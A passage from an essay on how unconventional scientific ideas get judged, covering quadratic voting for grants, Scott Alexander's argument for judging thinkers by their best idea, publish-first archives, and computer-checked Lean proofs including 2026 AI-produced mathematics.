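The voting experiment would use quadratic voting, in which each reviewer has a fixed number of credits and the credits used on a proposal are the square of the votes it gets from that reviewer. With 16 credits, a reviewer could give one vote to each of 16 proposals or four votes to a single favourite. This would work like a weaker golden ticket, since an enthusiastic reviewer could help a proposal a good deal but couldn't fund it alone. The experiment on grant length would be the most informative about the Hughes result, because it would compare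 the same kind of scientists, selected in the same way, who differed only in the length of their grants.

### Judging thinkers by their best idea

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argues in *Rule Thinkers In, Not Out* (2019) that one good original idea should earn an author a hearing, whatever nonsense the same person has written. He imagines a machine that prints scientific hypotheses, half of which are false and the other half true and as important as relativity. He thinks this machine would be the most valuable object in the world, even if only one hypothesis in a hundred were true. He compares original thinkers to the machine, since they can produce bad ideas along with important ones. Isaac Newton looked for codes in the Bible, and Linus Pauling believed that vitamin C cured everything.

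An invented example shows when this advice is sound. Suppose one thinker in 100 is gifted, and a gifted thinker's unusual ideas are right 10% of the time, while everyone else's are right 0.1% of the time. An unusual idea from a stranger then has a 0.2% chance of being right. Someone whose only unusual idea so far was right has about a 50% chance of being gifted, so their next one has a 5% chance of being right. If they have also been wrong nine times, that chance is still about 3%. Each success multiplies the odds that a person is gifted by 100, and each failure multiplies them by about 0.9, so it takes about 44 failures to cancel one success.

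These figures support Alexander's claim that successes should count for much more than failures. But he recommends a writer with one good idea and 99 terrible ones, who would fail this test. He concedes that so many bad ideas should make a reader more suspicious of the one that looks good.

Alexander's argument assumes that judging ideas is much easier than having them. One commenter objected that checking takes a lot of time, having spent tens of hours on one academic's claims in a neighbouring specialty. The commenter added that if half of an author's claims are obviously false, many of the others are probably false in ways that are harder to notice. Alexander's assumption holds for a short proof, but not for the claim that a bacterium causes ulcers, which took years of trials to test.

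Another critic said that a community has to know whose conclusions it can build on without rechecking them, and that ridiculing obviously bad reasoning helps it find out. This is a rare defence of ridicule itself, but it doesn't explain why a plain public list of the errors wouldn't serve the same purpose. The critic later moved towards that view and preferred sharing information about misleading arguments to discouraging people from hearing them. Alexander replied that he had been thinking of books, that people judge less well when they meet a charismatic person, and that he wished he had included more warnings.

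One commenter proposed, as a compromise, that a few "angel investors" study wild ideas closely while everyone else ignores each idea until those readers vouch for it. Another imagined a chain of such readers, each harder to convince than the one before. This resembles the long series of lenient stages that Lagziel and Lehrer found comes close to a perfect choice. Both proposals still need a first reader, and neither commenter said who would pay for that person's time.

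Alexander's rule uses reputation better than editors seem to, because it rewards people for having been right instead of for having a famous employer. But it works only after others have confirmed one of a person's successes, so it would have led a reader to Newton's later work and not to Ramanujan's first letter.

### Publishing first, reviewing later

An unknown author could skip the first reader if journals stopped deciding what gets published. *Publishing Without Journals* (Lorig, 2026) proposes an archive where a paper counts as published once its author deposits it. Approved readers would then comment and vote, and the author would reply. Any approved reader could also publish a corrected or extended version with a permanent link to the original, so that credit for an idea stayed with whoever had it first.

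Lorig argues that judgement before publication is unreliable, citing a 1982 experiment by Peters and Ceci. They resubmitted twelve published articles to the psychology journals that had printed them, after replacing the authors' prestigious institutions with invented obscure ones. Three of the 38 editors and reviewers noticed the resubmissions. Nine papers went through review again, and the journals rejected eight, mostly for serious flaws in method.

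The result may be mostly chance rather than prejudice against obscure institutions. A journal that rejects 80% of submissions at random would reject at least eight out of nine papers about 44% of the time. To test for prejudice, Peters and Ceci would have needed a second set of resubmissions with the famous institutions left in place.

Parts of Lorig's plan already exist. Readers have commented on published papers on the website PubPeer since 2012, and a platform called Octopus publishes research in small linked pieces without accepting or rejecting any. In 2022–2023, the journal *eLife* stopped making accept-or-reject decisions after review, and it now publishes every paper it reviews, together with the reviews. Its editors still choose which submissions to review, so it has kept desk rejection.

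The main difficulty is that few people comment. Only about 7% of the preprints posted in 2020 on bioRxiv and medRxiv, two archives for biology and medicine, had received a comment after roughly seven months. The comments were mostly useful criticisms and corrections. Lorig suggests crediting reviewers for their comments and having a small group of editors request a minimum number of reviews for each paper, which would bring back much of the work the plan was meant to save.

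Lorig also admits that readers pay more attention to famous authors and fashionable subjects, and that votes would probably add to this. Real names make it risky for junior researchers to criticise senior ones, so Lorig would let critics use a stable pseudonym that the archive had verified.

Publishing first shortens the wait for a journal. In one survey, conservation biologists reported a median wait of fourteen weeks and thought six would be reasonable. But a few weeks are a small part of the problem for an unconventional idea, which usually lacks readers. Other mathematicians overlooked Thomas Royen's proof, for instance, even though it was already public.

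### Claims that a computer can check

In a few subjects, a computer can now do part of a reader's job. A person or an AI system writes out a mathematical proof in full in the programming language Lean, and a small program checks that every step follows from the ones before. Like Nicole's tables of polygons, the check gives the same answer whoever sent the proof. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, says in Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) that mathematicians like Lean mainly because it lets them work with people they have never met.

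On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code, far more than any referee could read. A day later, volunteers from the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after dozens of people had processed the code without errors and several independently written checking programs had accepted the proof.

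They could work so quickly because Mathlib, Lean's shared library, already contained the precise statement of the hypothesis, and experts had examined it there. A computer can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but somebody has to confirm that the statement means what its author says. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example in two lines of code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem. The code states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. This is false in Lean, where the natural numbers include zero, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, though no valid proof of it could exist.

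The same post looks at the mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, of which 290 came with Lean code. In about 38 of those, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not said that it did, but a hurried reader who saw the Lean code could easily assume so. Understanding the formal statements of some advanced theorems also requires reading thousands of lines of definitions.

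OpenAI's work on quantum Yang–Mills theory, the theory behind the strong nuclear force, needed that kind of reading. In October 2026 the company announced a computer-checked proof that the theory exists as a mathematical object in four dimensions. Five outside experts still examined it, and *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) explains why. The computer had settled whether the proof was valid, so they examined whether it proved the theorem OpenAI had announced. On 3 November they were still comparing the formal definitions with the ones physicists and mathematicians use.

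The formal theorem was slightly too weak to establish that the object was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's proof passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the proof rests, an omission that no proof checker would detect. This took about a month, compared with a day for the Riemann hypothesis, largely because nobody had agreed in advance on what a formal proof would have to show.

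The committee had meanwhile become a filter itself, and its decision to hold back the material while it worked was controversial. On 25 November its members wrote that the group applying a policy on delay should not also set it. They released everything else they had from OpenAI before reviewing it, marked it as unassessed, and noted the problems they already knew about.

Few other fields can use such a check. The physicist Michael Douglas, a member of the committee, points out in *Axioms for physical reasoning* (2026) that most results in theoretical physics are not theorems. Physicists trust the arguments for them without a rigorous proof, so there is usually nothing for a computer to verify. He proposes stating the physical assumptions explicitly and using Lean to check what follows from them, which would at least show critics which assumption they have to dispute. *A gauge-invariant measure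 for lattice chiral fermions* (2026) includes a Lean check of its mathematics and a warning that much besides the logic can go wrong in physics.

Experimental work is harder to check this way. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) identified ten criteria that reviewers apply, using thirteen sets of reviewing guidelines, mostly from computer-science conferences. They judged that the only criterion reviewers can establish fairly reliably when they make a decision is whether the paper reports everything it should. Reviewers can partly check the work's correctness, but have no reliable way to establish its novelty or importance. Lean greatly improves the check on correctness for proofs but doesn't help with the other criteria.

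No program could have shown geologists in 1926 that continents move, or gastroenterologists in 1984 that a bacterium causes ulcers. Lean would not have helped Ramanujan much either, since his letters mostly gave formulas without proofs. Even a mathematician with a certified proof still has to find readers. The Yang–Mills committee, which has offered to look at other people's work on the theory, says it cannot promise to review every submission.
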